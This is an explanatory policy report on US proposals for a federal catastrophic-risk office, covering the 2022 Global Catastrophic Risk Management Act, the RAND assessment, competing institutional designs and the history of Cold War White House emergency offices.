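# Proposals for a US federal office or coordinator for catastrophic and existential risk

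## What US law already requires on catastrophic risk

No US federal office is responsible for managing the risk of a worldwide catastrophe. Different agencies handle parts of the work. NASA tracks asteroids, the Department of Energy maintains nuclear warheads, and the Department of Health and Human Services plans for pandemics. Proposals to put one person in charge of the whole differ mostly in where that person would work and what they could make other agencies do. Some would put a coordinator in the White House. Others would create an office in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) or in the White House science office, or appoint a chief risk officer for the entire government, modeled on the executives who track a large company's major risks.

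In December 2022, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act (the 2022 Act) as part of the annual defense authorization law. The 2022 Act requires the government to assess global catastrophic risks and plan for protecting civilians. It does not require anyone to manage the risks themselves, although the bill behind it went a little further toward requiring this.

### The two kinds of risk

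The Act's definitions are in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. Existential risk is "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Global catastrophic risk is the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Congress also listed examples of threats: nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, collisions with asteroids or comets, abrupt and drastic climate change, and accidental or intentional dangers from emerging technologies.

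Scholars often define existential risk more broadly than the Act does. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which the research organization RAND wrote for DHS under the Act, compares the Act's definition with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. Bostrom also includes outcomes that permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential, even if people survive. A misguided world government could therefore be an existential risk under his definition, but under the Act it would be one only if it ended in extinction.

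Definitions also differ on the minimum harm that makes a global catastrophe. A paper submitted to the UN's disaster-reduction office sets the minimum at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 meets that threshold, as Willis and colleagues point out, and cancer kills about 10 million people every year. The Act sets no numerical threshold, so whoever does the assessment has to decide how much harm is enough to count.

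The original bill defined a "threat" as something that could harm civilization at the global scale or lead to extinction. The enacted definition drops the reference to global scale and adds threats that could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure". Read literally, it would cover a danger to one country's power grid, which matters if an office ever takes its mandate from this text.

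### The offices involved

The Executive Office of the President, the group of offices that serve the president directly, includes three that are relevant here. The National Security Council (NSC) staff, led by the national security adviser, coordinates security policy across agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) assembles the president's budget and oversees agency management. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology. None runs large programs. Their influence comes from their closeness to the president and, in OMB's case, its role in the budget.

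The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) is the part of DHS, a cabinet department, that deals with disasters. It coordinates the federal response when the president declares an emergency or major disaster under the Stafford Act, the main disaster-relief law. *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents*, a report by Congress's research staff at the Congressional Research Service, says the president or the Secretary of Homeland Security can also assign FEMA incidents that fall outside that law. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 placed FEMA inside DHS. *The FEMA Act of 2025*, also from the Congressional Research Service, says the 2002 law also narrowed FEMA's mission and moved responsibility for many of its functions to the Secretary. The 2022 Act gives duties to both the Secretary and the FEMA Administrator, who works under the Secretary.

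### From S. 4488 to the enacted text

Senator Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, introduced the bill, S. 4488, on June 23, 2022. The other lead sponsor was Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The committee argued in *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) that the government should be better prepared for such catastrophes, even though they are unlikely and hard to foresee.

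The main provision of the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), a bill, was an interagency committee that the president would have 90 days to set up. Its members would be senior representatives of the national security adviser, OSTP, the Director of National Intelligence, DHS, FEMA and about a dozen other departments and agencies. A senior representative of the president and FEMA's Deputy Administrator for Resilience would co-chair it. With the committee's help, the president would assess the risks and write a strategy for looking after civilians. The bill also required a report on whether the government's plans for keeping itself running would survive a global catastrophe.

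The bill gave this committee no staff, money or power to direct anybody. But its co-chair could speak for the president, and its list of reports gave members some reason to keep meeting.

Mark Green, a Republican representative from Tennessee, offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the House's defense bill in early July (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117–54*, 2022). A House companion bill followed on July 28, according to the legislative tracker in the American Institute of Physics' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*.

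On August 3 the Senate committee adopted a substitute text from Portman and Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, and approved the bill by voice vote. The substitute improved the bill by requiring an assessment every ten years instead of only one. The original had given the president a year to write the civilian strategy and 90 more days to produce a plan to implement it. The substitute made the strategy an annex to existing federal plans, removed its deadline, and dropped the implementation plan.

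By October, the interagency committee had been dropped as well. Peters and Portman's own amendment to the defense bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2022) for October 11, has the Secretary of Homeland Security conduct the assessment and only consult other agencies. It no longer gives the president any duties. Neither the amendment nor the committee's report explains the change. The final text, which became law on December 23, made the FEMA Administrator a joint coordinator of the assessment.

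(Anyone using the committee's report as a guide to the law should watch the dates. It came out on December 13, ten days before enactment, and it still describes the interagency committee in full.)

| Clause | Introduced, June 2022 | Committee version, August 2022 | Defense-bill amendment, October 2022 | Enacted, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interagency committee | President creates it within 90 days | Same, with more members | None; Secretary consults agencies | None; agencies supply senior designees |
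| Who answers for the assessment | President | President | DHS Secretary | DHS Secretary and FEMA Administrator |
| Assessment due | Once, within a year | Within a year, then every 10 years | Within a year, then every 10 years | Within a year, then every 10 years |
| Report on keeping the government running | 180 days after the assessment | 180 days after the assessment | None | None |
| Strategy for civilians | Within a year, implementation plan 90 days later | Annex to federal plans, no deadline | Annex, no deadline | Annex, no deadline |
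| Exercise | DHS leads, within a year of the implementation plan | DHS leads, within a year of the annex | DHS leads, within a year of the annex | FEMA Administrator leads, within a year of the annex |
| Review of intelligence and early warning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| New powers for the DHS Secretary | No clause | No clause | No clause | Expressly none, beyond coordinating |

Some of the smaller cuts concern intelligence and finance. The bill put the Director of National Intelligence on the committee, but the October and enacted membership lists do not include the position. The final text also omits the review of how well intelligence collection and early-warning systems detect these threats. The chair of the Federal Reserve was dropped at the last stage, as was the financial sector from the list of systems that planners should imagine failing. DHS and FEMA may still include anyone they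 think appropriate, so the intelligence agencies can take part, but nobody is required to ask them.

OMB does not appear in any of the four versions. Its absence may not matter much for a law about assessment, but it would matter a good deal for an office meant to shift money toward neglected risks.

### The duties and their deadlines

The Secretary and the FEMA Administrator must coordinate the assessment with senior designees of the national security adviser, OSTP, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and NASA, among others. The Secretary, in coordination with the Administrator, then reports to four committees of Congress: the House and Senate Armed Services committees, the Senate's homeland security committee and the House's transportation committee. The first report was due by December 23, 2023, and on a ten-year cycle the next is due in December 2033.

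The Act requires the report to give expert estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences stated separately. It must do the same for the most worrying individual threats where that is "reasonably feasible and credible". The report must also include a comprehensive list of threats, however unlikely, and a forecast of whether risk will rise or fall over the next ten years (the bill had said 30). Finally, it must propose ways to assess the risks better in future and recommend legislation to support that assessment. All these requirements concern understanding the risk, so a report could meet them without proposing any way to make a catastrophe less likely.

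The Secretary, working with the Administrator and the same agencies, must also set out a strategy for protecting civilians in an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan. These plans describe how agencies will work together in an emergency. Each annex must explain how the government would meet people's basic needs, work with states, tribes, companies and charities, and encourage individuals to prepare, as well as what help it would seek from allies.

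The U.S. Code requires planners to allow for a case in which several layers of critical infrastructure are down, state and local governments are largely unable to function, and the military can give little help because it is fighting or otherwise overstretched. Yet the triggering event, a "catastrophic incident", needs only to cause extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in "an area", so a very bad hurricane would qualify. The annex is therefore closer to an extreme form of ordinary disaster planning than to planning for the survival of civilization.

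Within one year of the annex, the FEMA Administrator must lead an exercise to test the strategy. The Secretary must also recommend to Congress what else the country should do to prepare and what extra legal authority agencies might need. These recommendations have no deadline of their own, but they can go into the Secretary's final report to Congress. That report is due within a year of the exercise and must describe the work on the strategy and the lessons of the exercise.

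Only the assessment has a fixed due date. The deadline for the exercise runs from the completion of the annex, and the deadline for the final report runs from the exercise. Since the annex has no deadline, DHS and FEMA could leave it unwritten for a decade without missing the deadline for the exercise or the report.

### The RAND assessment

DHS had the assessment written outside the department. Its science directorate and FEMA asked for support from the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND runs for DHS. The results came out about ten months after the statutory deadline. RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced them on October 31, and The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), a commentary dated November 13, places their publication two weeks before that date.

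Willis and colleagues covered the six hazards that the Act gives as examples. They took "emerging technologies" to mean artificial intelligence and synthetic biology, and covered the latter under pandemics. They searched research databases by keyword and synthesized what they found, using only unclassified and nonsensitive literature. For each hazard, they described how it might unfold and sorted the consequences into four categories, including deaths (to the nearest order of magnitude), damage to ecosystems and the breakdown of societies. They estimated likelihood where they thought it feasible and judged the quality of the evidence.

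Natural hazards have usable probability estimates. A volcanic eruption of the largest class has an annual probability of 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 15,000 years, which gives a roughly 0.2 percent chance over the Act's 30-year window. An asteroid or comet about 3 kilometers across, big enough to devastate the planet, strikes about once in 10 million years, so the 30-year chance is about three in a million. An object 30 meters across, which could destroy a city, strikes about once a century.

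Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80 percent. That range mostly reflects disagreement among the estimators and is of very little use to a planner. The study puts the probability of warming above 4°C at less than 1 percent. It considers 2°C likely, but catastrophic only locally or regionally. There is strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more frequent, but very little evidence for judging the odds of a laboratory accident or an engineered pathogen. The study gives no likelihood for an AI catastrophe. It describes the question as deeply uncertain, with little data or rigorous modeling to support any answer, and projects that AI will make several of the other risks worse.

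Willis and colleagues conclude that human activity has been raising global catastrophic risk and will probably keep raising it over the coming decade. They expect the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to hold steady or fall, and could not say with confidence how much the risk from AI would change.

The study only partly meets the Act's terms. The Act first asks for an estimate of total risk over 30 years, but the study omits this from its list of tasks taken from the Act, and its summary contains no such figure. Leaving out a total seems defensible given how widely opinions differ on nuclear war alone, but Congress did ask for one. The study also carries the usual disclaimer that its results do not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion. Congress therefore has, in public, a contractor's literature review that the department does not have to defend as its own position.

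One of its tables shows why an emergency-management agency is a sensible lead for some of the six hazards but an odd one for others. The table sorts the possible measures against each hazard by whether they would make the event less likely, interrupt it once it has begun, reduce its effects, or help with recovery. For nuclear war, reducing the likelihood means easing international tensions and cutting arsenals. For AI, it means building safe systems or pausing development until there are safety protocols. FEMA does none of this. FEMA's work is response and recovery, and there the table's entry for AI is "not applicable", because nobody knows well enough what an AI catastrophe would look like. For supervolcanoes, there is no credible way to prevent an eruption, so warning, evacuation and recovery are nearly all that can be done.

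The study ends with five recommendations for "the United States and other countries". It says governments should include comprehensive risk assessment in how they manage these risks, fund a coordinated research program, write plans where the evidence is good enough to support them, talk more with other countries, and adapt their planning where uncertainty will remain. It does not specify which US federal office or official should carry out these recommendations.

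### What has happened since

As of late 2026, no public record of the annex, the exercise, the recommendations or the final report can be readily found. S. 4488 would have made the strategy public, apart from any restricted annex, but the enacted text dropped that requirement, so DHS could have finished the annex and kept it internal.

The exercise would be harder to miss, because large national exercises involve state governments and private companies. The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* describes four from before or around the time of the Act: terrorism in 2016, a mid-Atlantic hurricane in 2018, cybersecurity in 2020, and a Pacific Northwest earthquake and tsunami in 2022. The 2020 exercise shows that a current disaster can displace preparation for a rare one. FEMA's Administrator cancelled most of it because the agency was busy with COVID-19, and it is hard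 to see how an agency in FEMA's position could have chosen otherwise.

FEMA's own future has since come into dispute. President Trump set up a FEMA Review Council by executive order to carry out a "full-scale review" of the agency, and has called for eliminating it in its current form. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in January that the Secretary of Homeland Security, who co-chaired the council with the Secretary of Defense, generally echoed those calls. Congress was meanwhile considering its own overhaul, which a House committee had approved by 57 votes to 3 in September 2025. None of this repeals the 2022 Act, but the head of FEMA must lead the exercise while the agency's future is unsettled, and the annex is easy to put off because it has no deadline.

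### What the Act does not create

The Act sets up no permanent office. It assigns its duties to the heads of DHS and FEMA, who already run very large organizations, and to nobody whose main job is catastrophic risk. S. 4488 had named FEMA's Deputy Administrator for Resilience as a co-chair, but the final text gives no official below the two agency heads a leading role. It also doesn't require either of them to keep a team between assessments. The ten-year gap between assessments may suit volcanoes, but it is long for AI, where the 2024 assessment could remain the official account of the risk until the end of 2033.

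The duties also came without new money. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, reviewed S. 4488 in November 2022 and expected no effect on direct spending. It did not estimate the bill's cost to annual appropriations, which would fund any staff salaries. DHS and FEMA have to find the people and funds within their existing budgets, where DHS's earlier risk offices also had to compete for money.

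The enacted text gives the Secretary no new authority "except to coordinate and facilitate the development of the assessments and reports". None of the earlier drafts contained this clause. The Secretary can invite the Department of Energy or the Pentagon to send a senior designee. If the department sends someone junior or ignores the assessment's findings, the Secretary cannot change its budget or plans and can only complain to the president.

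## The main proposals and the powers they would give

Proposals for a federal body to manage catastrophic risk predate the 2022 Act, going back to at least 2004. Their proponents include a judge, a former White House counterterrorism chief, a law professor and two senators. Some proposals specify where in government the body would sit and what procedure it would follow, with reasons for both, while others do little more than name it.

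Boyd and Wilson (2021), writing about New Zealand, set out the qualities such a body would need before considering where to put it. They wanted it to be anticipatory, central, coordinating, apolitical, transparent, adaptive and accountable. In Washington, some of these qualities conflict. An office close to the president would be central and able to coordinate, but hard to keep apolitical. An independent institute would be easier to keep apolitical, but it would be less central and would find it harder to coordinate.

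### Posner's center and review board

In 2004 Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge known for applying economics to law, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. The book focuses on asteroid impacts, global warming, bioterrorism and the remote chance that a particle accelerator starts a chain reaction that destroys the Earth. Posner thought that governments were neglecting all four, and that cost-benefit analysis could show this even where nobody knows the probabilities.

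One of his methods divides what a government spends each year on preventing a disaster by what the disaster would cost. The result is the annual probability at which that spending would break even, assuming it removed the risk entirely. In a hypothetical example, a government that spends $10 million a year to prevent a $100 trillion disaster is acting as if the annual chance were one in 10 million. If scientists think the chance is higher, the government is probably spending too little. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, found this method of limited use because it can show that a government should do more, but not how much more or what it should do.

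Posner's reforms start with his own profession, the law. In the chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, he argues that reducing these risks cannot be left to scientists, and that lawyers and judges contribute little because too few of them are comfortable with scientific questions. He finds "modest comfort" in the danger being greater several decades from now than it is today, since that leaves time to prepare.

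He also proposed several new bodies, including one that The Complete Review's review of *Catastrophe* calls a "Center for Catastrophic-Risk Assessment and Response". Joseph St. Cyr's 2006 review of the book describes it as a forum where different professions and academic disciplines would work on risk together, and mentions it alongside university centers for disaster research in Delaware and Colorado. That sounds more like a research institute than a federal office, although, given the word "Response" in its name, it may have been meant to have a more active role.

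Posner would give the stronger powers to other bodies. According to a hostile review quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of catastrophe* (2004), a federal board could forbid some scientific research, and a "science court" of experts would review dangerous government projects. Posner also wanted an international environmental agency under the United Nations and an agency against biological weapons, possibly within the World Health Organization or Interpol. The board's power to forbid research is the strongest in any of the American proposals described here, but it would not help with risks such as volcanoes or nuclear war.

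The hostile reviewer called Posner "addicted to the rule of experts" and argued that only political negotiation can resolve differences over risk. Mises Daily's *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006) argued from a libertarian position that the book was meant to scare people into accepting bigger government. Bayesian Investor Blog (2005), by contrast, complained that Posner's solutions did little about the bad incentives that had kept governments from preparing, and that the center was the closest he came to addressing them.

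The complaint about expert rule is fair against a board with a veto, but it hardly applies to a center that studies risks. The complaint about incentives is stronger against the center, because nobody has to act on its findings. Posner may not have minded either complaint, since he offered his measures for discussion and not for immediate action, as Stone (2005) notes in *Anti-Prognostication*.

### A National Warning Office

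Richard Clarke was a senior White House official in charge of counterterrorism and cybersecurity, and was among those most worried about al-Qaeda before the September 2001 attacks. In *Warnings* (2017), Clarke and R. P. Eddy, who had also worked on the National Security Council, studied experts they called Cassandras, who correctly predicted disasters but were ignored. One of them, Ivor van Heerden, modeled storm surges at Louisiana State University and concluded that the New Orleans levees could not withstand a hurricane like the one that later flooded the city.

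In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke called for a National Warning Office in the Executive Office of the President. He argued that busy senior officials rarely look for additional problems, and that departments usually set up an office for a problem only after someone has discovered it. The new office would have a broad and deliberately vague mandate so that it could look across departments for new threats. It would leave aside ongoing problems such as obesity and concentrate on possible disasters that no part of government is addressing. It would also encourage agencies to tolerate dissent from qualified experts, and bring together a small group from every cabinet agency to share early signs of trouble.

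Clarke's outline would let the office search, warn and convene, but gives it no power over agencies' budgets or plans. It does not specify the head's rank, the staff size or how the office would be created. In *Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, Clarke and Eddy go somewhat further on what the government should do with a warning. According to Garber (2017), they recommend surveillance, hedging, mitigation and prevention, and a communications strategy to win over reluctant officials and the people who control budgets.

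Restricting the office to unaddressed disasters could exclude most work on nuclear weapons and pandemics, because many agencies already work on both, whether or not they do it well. Yet *Warnings* includes pandemics and nuclear winter among its seven future catastrophes. Whoever drafted the office's mandate would have to choose between finding new threats and judging whether the government is doing enough about old ones.

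The office would also need a way to tell credible warnings from unfounded ones. Clarke and Eddy offer a "Cassandra Coefficient", a list of 24 factors about the warner, the issue, the decision-makers and the critics. An analyst asks, for instance, whether the predicted event has ever happened before, whether responsibility is spread so widely that nobody feels obliged to act, and whether the decision-makers can understand the data. The analyst has to weigh the answers by judgment because there is no formula for combining them. At an event reported in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke added that real Cassandras are recognized experts, work from data and invite colleagues to prove them wrong.

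Bayesian Investor Blog's *Book review* (2018) called the authors better than average at choosing which warnings to investigate, but said they had not convincingly explained how they did it. A reader of Clarke's article objected that if enough people forecast disasters, a few will be right by luck. This seems a serious difficulty, because the past cases in the article are all warnings that came true, so they cannot show how often the same list of factors would have picked out a false alarm.

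Clarke's own chief worry shows how hard the choice would be. When asked at MIT to rank the threats, he stressed sea-level rise and said the sea could rise 6 to 9 meters by 2050 or 2075, far faster than mainstream projections. But the climate scientist James Hansen, who was right about global warming in the 1980s, had warned of something similar, so by the standards of *Warnings* the warning came from a proven Cassandra. A National Warning Office would have had to decide whether to give the president that figure, and Hansen's record alone would not be enough to decide it.

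It is also unclear whether a shortage of warnings was the problem. Hansen told Congress about climate change in 1988, and Clarke writes that the White House responded with a gag order. A White House office might have gotten his warning to the president faster, but a president who didn't want to hear it could have silenced the office too.

### A review inside the White House budget office

The most fully developed of these designs uses the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews agencies' draft regulations, instead of creating a new office. When an agency wants to issue a major rule, it estimates the costs and benefits, OIRA reviews the estimates and suggests changes, and a court may later examine the record if someone sues. In this process, neither OIRA nor the court asks about rules that agencies never proposed.

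Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, thinks this works tolerably well for car safety or air quality, where agencies have clear mandates and long practice. He thinks it works badly for catastrophic risks, where agencies are more likely to err by doing nothing. He gives several reasons for this inaction. For advanced AI and bioengineering, it is hard to say which agency should consider the risk. Most of the people who would suffer live abroad or are not yet born, so they don't vote in American elections. The odds of a catastrophe in any one presidential term can also look negligible. A one-in-a-million annual risk of an asteroid strike adds up to about a 5 percent chance over 50,000 years, but that is far longer than politicians plan for.

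(Livermore is careful about psychology, which people often blame for the neglect. People ignore very small probabilities, but they also overestimate vivid and dreaded ones, and films supply plenty of vivid catastrophes. He does not claim to know which tendency wins overall.)

Livermore proposes a government-wide Catastrophic Risk Review, which the president would start by executive order. OIRA would supervise it and provide some of the staff, and a group drawn from the agencies would add expertise. The public would have at least one chance to comment. The reviewers would look for measures whose benefits exceed their costs, such as regulations, research subsidies or new laws. They would begin with an intensive effort to work through a backlog of neglected risks, then make regular updates. Livermore says OIRA is already badly overstretched and would need more money from Congress, but he gives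 no figure.

OIRA has occasionally pushed agencies to act. John Graham, its administrator under George W. Bush, sent about a dozen public "prompt letters" asking agencies to consider particular steps. For example, he asked for food labels to show trans-fat content, and he asked the workplace-safety agency to look into requiring defibrillators. Barack Obama later ordered every agency to review its existing rules, and the agencies found several hundred changes that were expected to save billions of dollars.

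Livermore writes that neither precedent produced overwhelming results and that both may have drawn agencies away from better work. Both also seem easier than a catastrophic risk review would be. Obama's order had agencies review rules they had written themselves, whereas a review of engineered pandemics would have much less to start from.

The Review could recommend measures but not impose them, so Livermore tries to make its advice hard to dismiss. It would cover the whole government, because agencies could dismiss a prompt letter as one administrator's personal view. It would use cost-benefit analysis rather than the precautionary principle (roughly, that a government should avoid serious harm even when the evidence is uncertain), because OIRA exists to do cost-benefit analysis. And it would invite public comment, because critics faulted the closed process the Obama administration used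 to estimate the damage done by carbon emissions.

This partly answers an objection Stone had made to Posner, that regulators may not follow cost-benefit analysis in practice. Stone cited two economists who, after studying water policy, advised their colleagues to stop refining their advice and instead design institutions that make officials learn from mistakes. Livermore's Review is an attempt to design such an institution.

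### Committees, strategies and offices for one hazard

In October 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Council on Strategic Risks called for a White House Strategy on Confronting Strategic Security Risks. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the strategy would bring together planning on biological, climate and nuclear threats, and combine analysis by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies with early warning from diplomats. Someone would still have to make agencies follow such a strategy.

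The interagency committee in S. 4488, the 2022 bill, would at least have given the agencies a place to meet. Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Mike Rogers, backed the bill partly because it would help the Defense Department weigh these threats against others such as nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, also backed the bill, and its *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* compares the $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States with the $65 billion that the White House thought it needed to help prevent another pandemic. On those figures, the $65 billion would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a similar pandemic by as little as 0.4 percentage points. This is a strong argument for spending on pandemic prevention but a weaker one for the committee, which had no money to spend.

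The National Climate Adaptation and Resilience Strategy Act, a bill introduced in 2022, has a narrower scope. It provides for a White House chief resilience officer, who would lead work on a national strategy for adapting to climate change, with help from agency working groups. The bill is closer to the usual idea of a coordinator than most catastrophic-risk proposals are, since it makes one designated official responsible for one document. But the officer's role would not cover risks such as engineered pathogens or asteroids.

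A February 2026 plan carried by The Republic of Agora (2026) covers only biological threats but would give its office more authority. It calls for a White House Office of Biopreparedness, a senior directorate of the NSC staff with "budget integration authority" over federal biopreparedness programs. The office would give Congress an integrated plan for biodefense spending and review every year whether the country has the vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures it needs. It would also oversee a strategy for medical supply chains and coordinate response and recovery.

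Other groups have worked on existing government arrangements. The nonprofit Global Shield seeks policies on "all forms of global catastrophic risk", according to its job notice for a *US Policy Manager*. Founders Pledge, a charity that gave it $550,000, says Global Shield held a policy summit in September 2024 and has worked on carrying out the 2022 Act and on a review of plans to keep the government operating. FAS organized its recommendations for the new administration by subject, and its *Bold Global Security Policy for 2025 and Beyond* covers nuclear weapons, biological risks and other disasters separately.

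The least detailed recommendations hardly specify a design. For instance, Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) took up a British report's call for governments to handle extreme risks as a company might, through a single senior official. Such a recommendation can draw attention to the problem, but a drafter would have to work out nearly all the details.

### How the designs compare

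| Proposal | Location and leadership | Hazards | People and money | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posner's center, 2004 | Perhaps a research institute | Catastrophic risks of all kinds | Scholars and practitioners | Assess |
| Posner's review board, 2004 | Federal | Dangerous research | Experts | Forbid research |
| Clarke and Eddy's National Warning Office, 2017 | Executive Office of the President; no rank given for the head | New threats that nobody is addressing | Small group from the cabinet agencies | Search, warn and convene |
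| Interagency committee in S. 4488, 2022 | Co-chairs from the White House and FEMA | Global catastrophic and existential risks | Senior agency officials; no money of its own | Help the president assess and plan |
| Livermore's Catastrophic Risk Review, 2022 | OIRA, inside OMB | Environmental, technological and socio-economic catastrophes | OIRA and agency staff; new money from Congress | Assess, convene and recommend |
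| Chief resilience officer, 2022 | White House | Effects of climate change | Agency working groups | Lead a national strategy |
| Office of Biopreparedness, 2026 | Senior directorate of the NSC staff | Biological threats | NSC staff | Integrate budgets, review countermeasures and coordinate response |

Proposals that cover a narrower range of hazards tend to grant stronger powers. Posner's board could forbid only research, and the Office of Biopreparedness would have a role in budgets only for biological threats. The bodies with the broadest remits would mostly assess and advise. This pattern may reflect caution, or it may just be easier to ask for substantial power when it is clear which agencies would lose some.

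### Advice or authority

How much power a body needs depends on why the government neglects these risks. An office that finds and delivers warnings may be enough if officials don't know about the risks, but if they know and have no reason to act, someone has to change their incentives.

Clarke's proposal largely assumes that leaders lack good warnings, but in several of his examples the problem seems to be that people were warned and didn't act. At MIT, he described a data scientist who repeatedly warned the credit company Equifax that hackers could get in. Several people shared responsibility for fixing the weakness, and the company did not act in time. Better-written warnings also won't do much about the resistance he described among leaders to solutions they find ideologically abhorrent, such as new taxes or regulations.

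Garber's objections support the same conclusion. He writes that NASA, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and other agencies already employ people who understand these dangers but lack resources. He adds that senior officials spend their time on China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and that *Warnings* doesn't explain how to rank threats from hostile states against sea-level rise. If Garber is right, the useful power is control over money. "Budget integration" could mean as little as combining agencies' requests in one document or as much as changing them. Even the weaker version would let Congress see which parts of the work no agency had asked to fund.

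The argument against giving such a body real authority is that many of its decisions would be about values, and voters haven't chosen the experts who would make them. Parson makes this argument more carefully than Posner's hostile reviewer does. Restricting laboratory research, for example, raises the question of how committed a society is to pursuing knowledge, and fighting bioterrorism involves a tradeoff between security and liberty. Parson doubts that anyone can settle such questions by adding up what individuals would pay. The problem mostly disappears for asteroids, where the only issue is how to buy safety cheaply.

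The right amount of authority probably depends on the hazard. An unelected official could reasonably insist that NASA spend more on finding asteroids, but should bring the choice of whether to close down a field of biology to the president and Congress.

### One official, an office or a process

Clarke wants a dedicated office because busy people don't look for new problems. The same reasoning counts against a lone coordinator with few staff, who would soon be busy with the latest crisis, and against a committee whose members all have other jobs. Livermore's proposal wouldn't require a new office, but it would add work to OIRA, which by his own account can barely manage what it has. Without the extra money, OIRA could finish his Review late, as it already does with other work.

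Some people will call any of these proposals unnecessary bureaucracy. FAS anticipated this objection and replied that with so much at stake "we cannot afford to take chances". That doesn't really answer it, because high stakes justify doing something effective, and skeptics question whether another committee would be effective. A better answer would identify a decision that no existing office can make, such as moving money from a well-funded hazard to a neglected one.

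Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) give a milder reason for not settling on a new body. In their advice to governments in general, they grant that some political systems may need structural reform, but say that officials can begin to understand these risks better without waiting for it. This is sensible up to a point, but the researchers also list weak risk management, missing technical expertise and failures of imagination among the faults of public administrations, and an agency with those faults might not correct them unprompted.

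Garber, by contrast, argues that adding one more unit to the White House is too small a change. He thinks the new threats call for a national security system that brings together the people who allocate resources, run operations and develop technology. He says Clarke and Eddy never consider whether the whole system needs rebuilding. He may well be right, but a president could open a warning office in a few months, while rebuilding the national security system would take years and need support from Congress.

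### Executive order or statute

Livermore prefers to begin with an executive order because it shows agencies that the president cares. An order is also quick and needs no vote in Congress except on funding.

The drawback is that the next president could easily drop a review that rests on one president's order, while catastrophic risks need attention for decades. Livermore himself notes that after a change of president, agency staff often have to start undoing the previous several years' work. He hopes the work will become a long-term routine, and expects that a systematic process will look less like one administration's preference. It is hard to be confident of that when the process depends so heavily on presidential support.

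A statute is harder to undo than an executive order, which is the main reason to create a post by law, as the chief resilience officer bill would. But Congress can weaken a proposed body before creating it, or drop it, as it did with the interagency committee in S. 4488. A president who wanted a strong coordinator might do better to create the post by executive order and then ask Congress to make it permanent, though a later president could abolish the post if Congress had not yet agreed.

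### All hazards or only the most extreme

Posner and Livermore would apply one kind of analysis to very different dangers. Parson's main objection to Posner is that this doesn't work because the responses have too little in common. Tracking and deflecting asteroids requires public spending, climate change calls for regulation and investment, and the accelerator risk requires a decision about whether to run an experiment. Parson observes that even Posner kept abandoning his framework in favor of arguments specific to each risk.

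This is a stronger argument against a single formula than against a single office. A coordinator doesn't have to rank asteroids and engineered viruses on one scale to notice that nobody is responsible for one of them. Parson himself sees value in treating the risks together, because it draws attention to them, and he expects science to produce more of them. An office limited to today's list would need a new mandate for each new risk. Separate offices have the advantage that their staff can know the subject. The Office of Biopreparedness could review vaccine stockpiles in detail, which a small all-hazards team probably could not do.

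Another question is how bad an event must be to count. Parson points out that for climate change and bioterrorism, the greatest expected losses may come from middling catastrophes rather than the very worst. In an invented example, a hazard has a 1 percent chance each year of killing a million people and a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion. The smaller disaster accounts for 10,000 expected deaths a year and the larger for 8,000. An office that looked only at extinction would miss more than half of the expected deaths.

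Livermore would answer that the sum counts only the people alive at the time and leaves out the future lives that a catastrophe would prevent if it killed everyone. The more weight someone gives those future lives, the more reason they will see to separate the office from ordinary disaster planning and have it concentrate on extinction, however unlikely extinction is.

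## The White House emergency offices of 1950 to 1973

From 1950 to 1973, a succession of standing preparedness offices in the Executive Office of the President planned for nuclear war, and from 1953 they also coordinated federal disaster relief. They served five presidents from both parties. Richard Nixon abolished the last one, the Office of Emergency Preparedness (OEP), in 1973, and six years later the government brought most of its duties together in the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

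The work was mainly mobilization, which meant turning the country's factories, workers and raw materials over to a war effort, and civil defense, which meant protecting civilians from attack with warnings, evacuation and shelters. Presidents combined the two and separated them again, which explains most of the name changes.

### A board that could only advise

Congress created the first of these bodies, the National Security Resources Board, in the National Security Act of 1947. The board, made up of a chairman and seven cabinet secretaries, was to advise the president on mobilization, including reserves of critical materials and the relocation of industry away from likely targets. Under the act, it had to use other departments' staff and facilities as far as possible.

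*Our Missing Shield* (Yoshpe 1981), a history of civil defense written for FEMA, calls the board "a troubled agency". Its chairman, Arthur Hill, wanted it to run some current security programs as well as plan for future ones. President Truman repeatedly refused, and Hill resigned in December 1948. Truman could not get the Senate to confirm his choice of successor, so the board had no full-time chairman for 16 months. John Steelman, a presidential assistant, filled in part-time.

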